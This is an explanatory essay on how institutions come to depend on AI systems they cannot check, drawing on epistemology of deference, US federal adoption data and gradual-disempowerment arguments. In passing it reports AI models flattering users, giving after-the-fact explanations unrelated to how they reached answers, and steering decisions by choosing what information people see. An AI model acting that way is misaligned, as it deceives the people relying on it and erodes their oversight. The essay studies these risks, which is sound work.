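# Institutional dependence on AI systems that exceed human knowledge, and how it can be audited

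## What it means to depend on a system that knows more than you do

An institution depends on an AI system when it could no longer do its job to an acceptable standard without the system, or could no longer tell whether the system was right. Ministries, banks, armies, courts and laboratories increasingly act on the output of AI systems, some of which hold more knowledge than any person or committee the institution could consult. A clerk can check a payslip produced by payroll software by working it out by hand, but there may be nobody who can do the equivalent for an AI system that exceeds its users' knowledge.

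Suppose a finance ministry gets its budget forecasts from an AI model. Each quarter, the ministry's economists give the model tax returns, customs records, price data and draft legislation, and it forecasts revenue, spending and the deficit for the next five years. These forecasts have been more accurate than the economists' own used to be. The economists can rerun the model and get the same numbers, but they cannot reach them by any method of their own, and the minister has to sign a budget based on them.

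### The withdrawal test

One way to separate use from dependence is to ask what would happen if the system were gone tomorrow. The organisation theorists Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik similarly judged how critical a resource is by whether an organisation can go on functioning without it, as Nienhüser (2008) describes in *Resource Dependence Theory*. Price is a poor guide to how critical a resource is. The ministry may pay less for its AI model than for its cleaning contract and still find the model much harder to do without.

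The test can bring out three kinds of dependence:

- Operational dependence: the work stops. The ministry cannot produce a budget on time without the model.
- Epistemic dependence: nobody can judge the output. The economists have the last forecast in front of them and no means of telling whether it is sound.
- Supplier dependence: nobody else can provide the system. Only one company sells a model that does this job, or moving to another would take years.

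The ministry could have any one of these kinds of dependence without the others. If it had kept its old spreadsheet models in working order, losing the AI model would make its forecasts somewhat less accurate but would not make it miss deadlines, and its economists might still be unable to judge the AI forecasts they had been publishing. If three companies sold equivalent models, supplier dependence would largely disappear, but epistemic dependence would not change. Nienhüser quotes a rule from the sociologist Richard Emerson that fits the supplier case. It says that one party's dependence on another grows with how much it wants what the other controls, and shrinks with the availability of the same thing elsewhere.

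Standards also change as people get used to an AI system. Suppose that parliament, now used to the AI forecasts, expects a monthly figure for every region. The old spreadsheets still work as well as before, but they no longer meet that standard.

An organisation can hand work to a machine without losing control of it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes the same point about whole societies, where people who delegate decisions may keep the right to decide, a choice of replacements, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. The withdrawal test checks whether an organisation still has those things in practice.

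### Three senses of exceeding human knowledge

"Knows more than you do" can mean several things, and they cause different problems for anyone who has to check the output.

The most obvious way an AI system can know more than the people who depend on it is breadth. A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, learns from an enormous amount of writing across every field. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) expect much of the economic value of such systems to come from connecting ideas that no single person or organisation would have had time to bring together. The ministry's model can combine shipping data, employment law and the accounts of ten thousand firms in one forecast. A specialist could check each part, but no committee could assemble all the specialists every quarter. Leading models had this breadth well before late 2026. However, in *Architecting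 Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) report that models often misjudge the limits of their own factual knowledge and tend towards overconfidence.

An AI system can also produce results that no human had found. In 2026, AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. A new result can still be easy to check. If the ministry's model showed that VAT receipts fall five months after container bookings do, the economists might never have noticed this themselves, but they could test it against old data in an afternoon.

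The hardest case is skill that the system cannot put into words, just as most people cannot explain how they recognise a face. In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2019) argues that for advanced AI this problem has no general solution. He gives the example of a mortgage model that weighs a hundred facts about an applicant. A list of all hundred facts and their weights would be exact, but the applicant would learn nothing from it. Naming only the top two would make the explanation readable but inaccurate, because the other 98 also counted. His general argument treats an explanation as a compressed copy of the decision process. There are fewer short descriptions than long ones, so no method can shorten every long description without losing something, and some decisions will therefore have no exact explanation simpler than the model itself. Yampolskiy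 adds that people would be unable to follow some of the exact explanations that do exist.

The counting argument is sound, but it shows only that some decisions cannot be summarized exactly. It does not show that any particular budget forecast is one of them, and a ministry can usually manage with an explanation that is less than 100% accurate. The more practical problem is that a model can give an explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer. Marchal and colleagues note that the written reasoning current models produce can be a plausible story for an output that was already settled.

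As of late 2026, models are still weak at open-ended judgement, where there is no answer key, so they don't outperform people at everything. For example, they do poorly when asked which of two research proposals is better. A budget involves many such judgements, including whether to assume that the coalition will hold or that a trading partner will keep its word on tariffs. The model answers these questions in the same confident prose it uses to explain how VAT receipts follow consumer spending, which is a different kind of question.

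### When it is rational to defer

The ministry's position is less unusual than it looks. Hardwig (1985) begins *Epistemic Dependence* by observing that everyone believes many things without having the evidence for them, for example that smoking causes lung cancer. Let A be an expert with good evidence for a claim, and B a layperson with none. B may still have good reasons to believe that A has good reasons. Hardwig argues that this is enough to make B's belief rational, even if B has not done the inquiry and never could, and cannot weigh or perhaps even understand A's evidence. B's reasons are odd, though, because they support the view that A knows the subject without adding to the case for the claim itself.

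Hardwig argues that deferring to those who know more can be rational, mainly because the alternative is worse. A person who insisted on checking everything would end up with crude and poorly tested beliefs, because there is too much to check. And if deference were irrational, people would become less rational as their culture learned more, which he thinks cannot be right.

Scientists depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper from 1983 with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data. Five groups then divided up the analysis, measuring 300,000 interesting events to isolate 47 of the kind they wanted. Many of the authors would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the paper. Hardwig argues that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or the knowledge belongs to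 the group and to no single member.

Part of this also applies to the ministry. Economists who rejected the model on principle would go back to worse forecasts, which is hard to call rational. But Hardwig also holds that a chain of appeals to authority must end with someone who has the evidence. In the physics paper, the evidence is spread across the team, and for each number some member could say where it came from. The ministry's chain runs from the minister to the chief economist and ends with the supplier's engineers, who can describe how they trained the model but not why it puts next year's deficit at 2.8% of GDP.

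Philosophers disagree about whether a model can stand at the end of such a chain. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) denies that an AI system can have genuine expertise, however accurate its predictions. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, instead bases authority on being reliable and better placed to know, which some AI systems already are in narrow fields. Whether the system counts as an "expert" matters little to the ministry, which needs grounds either way for thinking that this source gets this sort of question right.

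There is also the question of how far deference should go. One view, preemptionism, holds that people should replace their own reasons with the authority's verdict. If a source is more accurate than you are, mixing in your own opinion can only drag the average down. Lange thinks this goes wrong with AI in particular. A human expert who is out of their depth may hesitate, or contradict themselves, and an AI system often gives no such sign. Lange would have users defer by default and hold back under four conditions, which translate easily to the ministry:

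- The question lies outside the field in which someone has validated the system. The model has a record on tax revenue and the minister asks it about a banking crisis.
- There is evidence of bias or repeated error. The forecasts have come out too optimistic in each of the last three election years.
- A comparably reliable authority disagrees, such as the central bank.
- The user knows something that the system probably did not take into account. The minister has decided to cut fuel duty and has told only two people.

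These rules are sensible, but they work only if staff can tell when each one applies. Staff have to know the field in which the model has been validated and keep the record of its errors by year. An institution that already relies heavily on the model for knowledge may not have people who can do this.

### Goldman's five sources of evidence, applied to a machine

Hardwig described the layperson's trust as blind. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers that too pessimistic. Novices who lack an expert's reasons may still have their own reasons for believing one expert over another. Goldman lists five sources of such reasons: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials, interests and biases, and track record. Suppose the ministry's model forecasts a deficit of 2.8% of GDP while an independent institute forecasts 4.1%. How much would each of Goldman's five sources help a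 novice decide which forecast to believe?

Arguments help a novice in two ways. Sometimes the novice can assess the premises and see that they support the conclusion. More often the novice cannot assess them and can only watch how the dispute goes. If one side answers every objection and the other cannot, that is some evidence that the first side knows more. Goldman warns against reading much into quick and polished replies, since skilled debaters give them too. A language model produces such replies on any subject, whether right or wrong, so an AI adviser's success in a dispute is close to worthless as evidence of knowledge. Checking the premises still helps where it is possible. If the model's written explanation attributes the lower deficit to customs receipts, an economist can check those receipts. That tests the stated reason, which may not be the one that drove the forecast.

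Agreement among experts seems like stronger evidence than it often is, and Goldman shows why with a short piece of probability. Let H be the claim that the deficit will stay below 3%, X the event that one adviser endorses H, and Y the event that another does. A single endorsement should multiply the novice's odds on H by

P(X | H) / P(X | not H)

and two endorsements should multiply them by

[P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)].

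If the second adviser is as likely to follow the first when H is false as when it is true, the last fraction equals 1 and the second endorsement adds no evidence. For example, suppose each adviser endorses H 80% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false. One endorsement raises a person's confidence in H from 50% to 80%. Two endorsements from advisers who err independently raise it to about 94%. If the second adviser instead agrees with the first nine times in ten whether or not H is true, confidence stays at 80% after both endorsements.

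Goldman's example is a guru with devoted followers. The AI equivalent is a second model trained on much the same material, which may make the same mistakes on the same cases (correlated error). Coady, in *When experts disagree*, objects that Goldman's principle does not hold in general and that the formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. Even if Coady is right, the ministry would have to work out something about how the two models go wrong before it could say how much evidence their agreement provides.

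Credentials are the least useful evidence for judging an AI system. Goldman treats them as another form of agreement, in which the certifying body vouches that a trainee has mastered the methods and facts it considers fundamental. An AI system's nearest equivalent is a set of test scores. An examiner who marks answers against a key can only ask questions that somebody has already answered, so the scores are least informative where the system exceeds human knowledge, which is the reason for using it. Marchal and colleagues accept that evaluation there will have to shift from the accuracy of outputs to qualities such as plausibility, testability and internal consistency. Testability helps, but plausibility and consistency are weaker evidence because a wrong forecast can easily have both.

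Evidence of interests and biases is still useful, but the ministry has to look for it in the model's supplier and training. Goldman cites a 1999 study by Mark Friedberg and colleagues, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of published reports on new cancer drugs funded by nonprofits and 5% of those funded by drug companies. A model has no shares and no career to protect, which Lange counts in its favour. But its supplier has interests, including in the ministry relying on the model more. Training can also bias a model, for instance towards answers that please the person asking, and checking for payments would not reveal this kind of bias.

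Goldman thinks that track record may be a novice's best evidence, and for an AI adviser it holds up better than anything else on the list, because a claim that only experts can assess today may be open to everyone later. His example is a prediction of an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Few people can judge it now, but anyone there on the day will be able to. Similarly, when the accounts for the year close, the ministry can see whether a budget forecast of 2.8% or 4.1% was nearer, without knowing how either adviser reached the figure. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) observes that people already judge simple machines by their track record. A patient trusts a doctor because of the doctor's training and experience, but the owner of a washing machine learns how far to trust the displayed run time by seeing how often it is right.

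The method also suits an institution better than an individual. *The emergent basis of expert trust* points out that Goldman's strategies need background information that novices do not always have, and Goldman admits that a juror has no chance to look up the records of rival witnesses. A ministry can keep its own records for as long as it likes. There are still several limits on what they can tell it:

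- Annual forecasts give one result a year. A model that beat the institute in seven years out of ten would look impressive, but a coin would do at least that well about 17% of the time.
- Suppliers replace their models. The record may belong to a version that the ministry no longer uses.
- Testing a model on past years is unreliable if it learned the outcomes of those years in training.
- Many of the ministry's questions are conditional. If the model forecasts the effect of raising VAT and the minister then leaves VAT alone, nobody will ever find out whether the forecast was right.
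- Good averages can hide a bad case. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) notes that a source may make reliable claims on average and still fail to recognise the limits of its reliability in a specific instance. In a budget the specific instance is often a recession, when the forecast is most important.

### Verification, audit and oversight

All five of Goldman's sources are ways of judging the adviser. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* describes the alternative of assessing the issue yourself, and explains that Goldman and later writers set it aside because experts by definition are better at this. The option is worth reconsidering when the adviser is a machine, since an answer can be much easier to check than to find.

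Verification, audit and oversight are different kinds of checking. Verification means establishing whether a particular output meets a stated requirement. An economist in the ministry does this when confirming that the forecast applies the tax rates now in law. An audit is an examination of a system, or of the institution that uses it, by someone independent of both, against criteria set beforehand. The national audit office carries out an audit when it reviews how the ministry tests and uses the model. Oversight is continuing responsibility for a system, with enough knowledge and authority to question, correct or stop it. The chief economist, who can refuse to send a forecast to the minister, exercises oversight.

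The authority to refuse is of little use to someone who cannot tell when to use it. Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that oversight depends on being able to check an output, work out what went wrong after a failure, and recognise when the system is operating outside the conditions where it works. They do not expect people to remain able to do the whole job by hand. In their medical example, a doctor may rely on AI for diagnosis but should still be able to list the possible conditions, spot a contradiction and know when to escalate. They say that below some minimum of understanding, the human keeps the formal role but can no longer perform it.

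The verification gap is the difference between what a system can produce and what the people responsible for it can check. In an economic model, Catalini and colleagues describe a similar "measurability gap" between what AI agents can carry out and what humans can afford to verify. Automating a task gets cheaper as computing does, but verifying it depends on human time and experience, which do not get cheaper in the same way. Catalini and colleagues therefore expect, on theoretical grounds, that the gap will widen, and they call work that is cheap to automate but too expensive to verify the "runaway risk zone". The verification gap is somewhat broader than the measurability gap because it also covers outputs that the present staff could not check however much money was spent.

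There is no agreed unit for measuring such a gap. Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge this about their own version, the gap between what AI can do and society's capacity to control it. They add that a widening gap does not prove that control is inadequate, since there may have been spare capacity at the start. An institution can still measure its own gap on a particular task. Suppose the ministry's forecast has 4,000 lines, and its economists can compare 400 of them with their own estimates in the week before publication. The other 3,600 go into the budget on trust. A new version of the model that forecast 10,000 lines would widen the gap, and so would the retirement of the two economists who understand corporation tax, even if every forecast were accurate.

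## How organisations and states come to rely on AI

A finance ministry whose economists can no longer produce a forecast without its AI model probably reached that point through a series of small decisions over several years, each sensible given the one before, rather than through a single decision to depend on the model.

### From a trial to a system nobody can remove

Reliance usually begins with work where mistakes do little harm. The ministry might first have the model summarise letters from business groups, which an official would otherwise have skimmed. Staff save time and the supplier gains a customer. According to FedTech's *Amid Historic Staffing Lows, AI Augments Federal Workers* (2026), the US Department of Veterans Affairs has an internal chatbot with more than 95,000 users, who report saving two to three hours a week. Stopping is easy at this stage because the old way of working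 is still in place. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that agencies had already retired about 9% of the AI uses in the US government's 2025 inventory.

Next the system builds up a good record. At Veterans Affairs, a system that supports decisions on benefit claims helped cut the average processing time from 141 days to 81. Veterans benefited, and managers had a result to show Congress. But how good a record looks depends on what the agency counts. The department reported getting 94% of individual issues right but only 83% of whole claims, which may contain several issues. If a claim has three issues, and each has a 94% chance of being right, all three will be right about 83% of the time (0.94 × 0.94 × 0.94). These rates cover all of the department's work, so they do not show how many of the errors came from AI. Still, a legislature could slow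 the growing reliance on AI at this stage by asking for the error rate per claim. At a House hearing in April 2026, Ryan Gallucci of the Veterans of Foreign Wars argued that quality should count for more than speed.

Institutions give an AI system more authority as it builds a good record. A ministry might let a model forecast fuel duty, then all revenue, so that its forecasting unit can produce far more with the same staff. The agency that runs Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, already relies heavily on AI to detect fraud. It processes 4 to 5 million claims a day and has roughly 500 fraud investigators, or 8,000 to 10,000 claims a day for each investigator. About 250 AI models run daily to flag suspicious bills, and the investigators concentrate on the riskiest. The agency reports a return of $14 for every dollar it spent on fraud prevention in the 2024 financial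 year. Jeneen Iwugo, who leads this work, says a "longer leash" lets the team do more with AI.

Rules can keep AI systems from gaining more authority. The White House Office of Management and Budget told US agencies to put safeguards on "high-impact" AI uses by 3 April 2026 or end those uses. The safeguards include testing before deployment, staff training and a way for people to appeal. In FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, Veterans Affairs reports that it met the requirements for its 90 deployed high-impact uses and had moved four others back to an earlier stage or retired them. A few agencies appear to have missed the deadline, and some reclassified their systems. Classification is an obvious weak point because the safeguards apply only to uses classified as high-impact. In August 2026 the federal personnel agency advised that AI which helps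 to evaluate job applicants probably does not need the stricter safeguards, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026).

Teams then shrink as the ministry stops replacing economists who leave, and the treasury gains the savings. In the US government, staff cuts have also pushed agencies towards AI. Jonathan Aberman, a company founder with a commercial interest in the subject, argues in FedScoop's *The government’s AI efficiency numbers look good. That should worry you* that such cuts encourage leaders to give AI more work than it is ready for and staff to defer to it. Cuts can also remove the people who understand the systems. The US tax agency lost 63 employees who had been working on AI. A union agreement or a minimum staffing rule could keep teams from shrinking, though the economists who stay may still lose their skills from lack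 of practice.

Once a ministry relies on an AI model for its forecasts, other people change their procedures to fit it. Departments send their data in the model's format, and the budget timetable allows one week for forecasting instead of six. Everyone who wanted faster figures benefits, and so does the supplier, because its product is now harder to replace. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) describes how railway gauges became fixed in a similar way. The United States had more than twenty incompatible gauges before its Civil War, and one of them became the standard largely because the Union won. Sunk costs, routines and the need for compatibility often contribute more to such lock-in than technical merit does. The ministry could limit its dependence by choosing formats and deadlines that would also work for a rival model or a team of people, but forecasting would be somewhat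 slower.

By now turning back has become expensive. Suppose the model saves the ministry €4 million a year. After the first year, returning to the spreadsheets would have cost €200,000. After the sixth, it would mean hiring and training 30 economists and persuading parliament to accept fewer figures, at a cost of perhaps €25 million. At every annual review it is cheaper to continue, even though doing so makes leaving later more expensive. A minister who switched back would get worse forecasts at once, and the protection against dependence on the model might benefit only a successor. At this stage a large price rise or a public failure is more likely to end the arrangement than an ordinary review.

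### What adoption figures count

Fifty-six US federal agencies reported 3,611 AI uses for 2025. Estimates of the growth since 2024 differ. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports a rise of 105%, from 1,757 uses. FedScoop reports a rise of nearly 70%, which is consistent with the 2024 total of 2,133 in its article *The US government's annual tally of AI uses is on its way*. The 2023 list had about 700 uses.

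Some of the growth comes from changes in reporting. NASA's reported uses rose from 18 to 425, which accounts for more than a quarter of the whole increase if the 2024 total was 2,133. A NASA spokeswoman told FedScoop that the jump did not come from a major change in the agency's use of AI. NASA had begun to list research and development projects that it used to leave out.

The inventory also does not cover the Department of Defense or parts of the intelligence community. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies certify many uses of ordinary commercial AI products as a group instead of listing each one, unless a use is high-impact. But the inventory includes many systems that nobody relies on yet, since most entries are pilots or have not reached deployment.

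About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures that Fortune reported in December 2026 in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60%.

Neither surveys nor inventories of AI use measure dependence. A survey counts a bakery that writes its adverts with a chatbot the same way as a lender that cannot approve a loan without its model. An inventory can give one line each to a system with 95,000 users and a pilot with five. The number of systems listed can fall while dependence rises, for example when an agency replaces ten small tools with one system that everybody needs. To apply the withdrawal test, an agency would have to report how long it could keep working without each system, how much of the system's output its staff could check by another method, and how many other suppliers could provide a replacement.

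### Gradual disempowerment

If many institutions go through these steps, the effects may reach beyond their own work. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power. Their argument has six claims:

1. Large social systems such as markets and governments serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will.
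2. People keep these systems in line partly by explicit acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems cannot run without human work and thought.
3. If the systems come to need less human work and thought, people lose some of both kinds of influence, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
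5. The systems affect each other, so trouble in one can make another worse. For example, a company can use its economic power to change the law.
6. If the systems drift far enough, and together, people will be unable to command resources or influence outcomes. Kulveit and colleagues count this as an existential catastrophe.

Most of the argument depends on the second and third claims. A government needs its citizens to pay taxes, serve in the army and staff its offices, so it has reasons to educate them and avoid provoking them, whether or not it holds elections. Police officers and officials can also question or refuse orders. If AI companies paid most of the tax and AI systems did most of the policing and paperwork, a government would have fewer of these reasons to look after its citizens.

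The same thing can happen on a small scale in the ministry. When forty economists produce a forecast by hand, any of them might refuse to publish a figure that the minister made up, or tell a journalist about it. A minister who needs only the model and two people to run it has far fewer people to persuade. So as the ministry relies more on AI and less on its own staff, this informal check on the minister weakens.

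Kulveit and colleagues expect strong incentives to push states to rely on AI. A state that keeps people in charge of defence or economic planning may fall behind one that hands this work to AI. AI systems also work around the clock and, if their owners can control them, do not take bribes or build up power of their own. People stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which leaves employers with fewer human candidates and more reason to automate. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. Making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough, because the incentives would remain.

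Their main historical evidence comes from "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and tend to be less answerable to their citizens. This supports the third claim, but there are exceptions, such as Norway, which was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Good institutions can apparently survive for decades after a state becomes less reliant on its citizens' taxes. However, Norway still taxes its people heavily and needs their work, so it is only a partial test of what would happen if a state needed neither.

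People may not object to losing influence to AI. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined this for individuals by analysing 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. It rated each conversation for its potential to distort the user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement, or lead the user to act against their own values. Severe potential was rare. Its most common form, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential were rated more favourably than average. Some users later regretted sending personal messages that the AI had written. The ratings suggest that people may like handing over their judgement while they are doing it, although private chats are poor evidence about ministries.

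### Chancellorization

*The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) describes how power could shift inside a government while its formal structure stays the same. Under this shift, which Niu calls chancellorization, the ruler keeps the right to decide, but effective power passes to whoever selects the information and drafts the decisions. Niu draws the idea from Chinese imperial history, where emperors could not read everything their officials sent them.

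In the late Qin court, the chancellor Zhao Gao presented a deer to the emperor and called it a horse. Some officials agreed, and Zhao Gao later prosecuted those who had said it was a deer. Afterwards the officials were too frightened to contradict him, so the emperor could no longer learn the truth from them. Niu compares this to how companies train language models on human ratings, which can reward a model for agreeing with the user.

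Under the Tang dynasty, eunuchs who carried documents to the emperor gradually gained the power to decide which ones he saw first. This let them influence his decisions without forging anything, since a report of famine could not affect a military campaign he had already approved. Today, many AI systems search a large collection of documents and pass only the closest matches to the model. The user sees an answer based on those matches and usually does not know what the search left out.

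In Ming China, secretaries attached a proposed reply to each document sent to the emperor. He could write his own answer, but he had so many documents that the draft usually became the decision. A finance minister who receives a forecast from an AI model is in much the same position. Approving the forecast takes a signature, while rejecting it means delaying the budget and finding someone to make another forecast. The minister also risks more blame for wrongly overriding the model than for making the same error by following it, because a minister who relied on an advanced tool can point to it in defence.

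Courts and parliaments already use AI for drafting. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, in Brazil, passed an ordinance written entirely by AI. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders mention this law in *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*, published on Schneier on Security, and report that a fifth of US state legislative staff said they were using AI by the end of 2024. They call this government "with" AI, as opposed to government by AI, and think its effects depend on who controls the tool. They worry less about a judge choosing an AI system as a personal aid than about one company's product being used throughout the courts. But Niu's account suggests that even a judge who chose the tool freely may end up signing its drafts.

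Niu also tests one consequence of the theory. If digital administration absorbs complaints before they become public, countries with more digital government should have fewer publicly recorded AI failures. Niu compared ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024, using a UN index of online government services, which runs from 0 to 1, and a database of AI incidents that relies on public reports. When a country's score on the index rose, the country was less likely to have any incident in the database the next year. The main estimate implies a drop of about 10 percentage points for every 0.1 rise in the index, but it is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A second method gives a significant result, with only six countries. The index had no clear effect on the number of incidents per person.

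This is weak evidence, and Niu accepts that it cannot rule out the simpler explanation that capable governments have fewer failures. The index also measures online services in general rather than AI specifically. Niu's case studies are more persuasive. Australia's Robodebt scheme wrongly demanded money from welfare recipients, and the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated parents as fraud suspects. Neither failure required an AI system that knew more than its users. Both countries scored very highly for digital government, yet the harm built up for a long time before the state corrected it.

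Niu proposes several remedies, including a log of the documents that a system found and left out, and a compulsory delay before officials approve important decisions. Such logs are useful only if agencies keep them. Graham (2026), in *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records*, reports that new guidance from the US National Archives does not treat every use of AI as creating an official record. An investigator who later examines how a decision was made may find little besides the signed document.

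### Resistance and delay

Jedlička thinks that accounts like Kulveit and colleagues' leave out most of what societies do when technology threatens them. The feedback loops in these accounts all make matters worse, but people also notice harm, argue about it and organise. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and striking Hollywood writers demanded limits on AI in 2023. The people whom AI displaces are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier workers. Jedlička also expects outcomes to differ between places. The European Union has stricter AI laws and stronger social protection than the United States, and China's government tightly controls both the technology and public debate about it. Jedlička therefore considers several different paths, some of which may involve serious conflict, more likely than a single worldwide loss of human influence.

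These are good reasons to doubt that disempowerment would proceed smoothly, but they give less reason to doubt that institutions will become dependent on AI. People protest when they lose a job or a benefit, but few voters will notice when a ministry can no longer check its own forecasts. Jedlička also concedes that the direct effects of early machine-breaking were often short-lived, and the lock-in he describes would make reliance on AI harder to undo.

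Others question how quickly this will happen. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the speed of social change will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They see existing institutions as a source of stability, but also as needing serious reform. Narayanan and Kapoor took a related view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute), calling AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are. In *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi similarly reject the prospect of a bureaucracy without people, even with human-level AI.

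The missed federal deadline and the many unfinished pilots fit the view that organisations change slowly, but slow adoption can still end in dependence. Electricity took decades to spread, and few hospitals could now manage without it for long. Slow adoption does give an institution time to decide which skills to keep and which suppliers to avoid. It also means that many ministries and firms can still easily turn back.

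*How AI Destroys Institutions* (Hartzog and Silbey, 2025) is much more pessimistic. Hartzog and Silbey argue that AI systems erode expertise, short-circuit decision-making and isolate people from each other, and they call current systems a "death sentence" for civic institutions such as universities and the rule of law. Their view is hard to reconcile with the gains in handling veterans' claims and finding Medicare fraud, unless the damage takes longer to appear than the benefits.

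### The case for accepting dependence

Refusing to rely on AI also has drawbacks. Medicare's 500 investigators could not read millions of claims a day, so without the models most fraud would probably go unnoticed. Veterans would also wait longer for decisions on their claims.

In a 2018 80,000 Hours interview, *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considered an AI system that recommends a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with physics that nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see whether the results are good, or refuse because they do not understand it. If they always refuse, they permanently give up a large range of things that AI could do for them. Competition makes refusal harder, because those who go slowly lose ground to those who do not. Christiano guessed that without competition the danger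 from AI might be about a third as large. Some danger would remain because people would still want the benefits soon.

How sure should an institution be before it accepts a proposal that it cannot understand? Suppose a sound proposal brings a benefit of 1 and an unsound one causes a loss of L. Accepting it pays on average only if the probability that it is sound is greater than

L / (1 + L).

If the possible loss from an AI's proposal equals the possible benefit, an institution should accept the proposal when it is more than 50% confident that it will work. If the loss is ten times the benefit, the institution needs to be about 91% confident, and if it is a thousand times the benefit, 99.9%. Refusing every proposal would make sense only if every possible loss were enormous, so it is far too cautious for low-stakes proposals such as reorganising a ministry's files.

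At the other end of the scale, the institution has no good way to reach the confidence it needs. If its only evidence is the system's record, it would have to see about 3,000 comparable proposals in a row turn out well before it could be 95% confident that fewer than one in a thousand is unsound. Few institutions have that many comparable cases, and even one disaster may be unacceptable. Approving a proposal and watching the results is reasonable when any harm would be small, quick to appear and reversible. The ministry can use a forecasting method it does not understand and compare the forecasts with the accounts a year later, but it should not let the model decide on the same basis whether to close the country's largest bank.

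### The November 2026 dispute

In November 2026 the heads of several AI companies argued publicly over how much people should hand over to AI. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said offering people a cure for cancer in return for losing "all agency and control" over the future would be "a terrible sales pitch". On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, publicly opposed any "handover" of society to AI.

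Three days later, Axios reported that some Anthropic employees believe people will and should safely hand over authority to superintelligent AI rather than fight to keep it. According to Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*, Anthropic disputed this and said that it trains Claude to preserve human control. In a post reproduced at length in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He argued that the case against autocracy also applies to government by AI. He wrote that even if autocracy made better decisions, which he doubts, people should not give up self-determination to get them.

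Amodei's earlier remarks help explain the suspicion. In late 2024 he predicted that AI systems "will be the leaders", and in February 2026 he said that "we really want to turn it over" to AI in life-critical cases. In his reply, he distinguishes government by AI, which he rejects, from automating particular tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. This is consistent with his earlier remarks if the life-critical cases are tasks of this kind. He also complained that some AI chief executives say AI should be "just a tool" but do nothing different in their products.

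All three executives reject handing government over to AI. But the distinction between governing and doing a task is harder to apply inside an institution. Forecasting revenue is a task, but the forecast determines how much the minister can spend on schools. If AI also drafts the spending options and summarises the objections, the minister may still make every decision but have little independent influence on any of them. The executives' reported statements do not address this kind of gradual transfer.

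AI companies are coming to rely on AI in the same way. Anthropic stated in its stock market filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026, and that each new version speeds up the development of the next. Amodei has said that the company does not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive leading models entirely on its own, but he did not say where the limit should be. Like the federal inventory, the 90% figure measures use. Assessing how far Anthropic depends on Claude would also require knowing how much of that code its engineers could still check or write without it.

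## Why the people in charge stop catching errors

Suppose a finance ministry keeps a team of economists to check its AI model's forecasts. In the first year they catch a dozen mistakes, and in the sixth year they catch none. The model may have improved, but the economists may also have become worse at checking it. They may have got used to accepting its figures, lost the skill needed to judge them, or run out of time to read them all. The ministry's rules may also require them to treat the model as right unless someone proves it wrong. These causes need different remedies. For example, a training course will not help economists who each now have ten times as many figures to check.

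### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it, or to miss problems the machine does not flag. An economist with this bias might approve a wrong revenue figure from a model, or overlook a missing tax because the model gave no warning.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested both kinds of mistake in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). They asked students to fly a simulated aircraft and watch its gauges. Some students also had a computer aid that monitored the gauges and signalled when to act. The students knew that the gauges were always right and that the aid was only usually right. When the aid missed an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, while students without it responded correctly to the same events 97% of the time. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed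 it in about two-thirds of cases.

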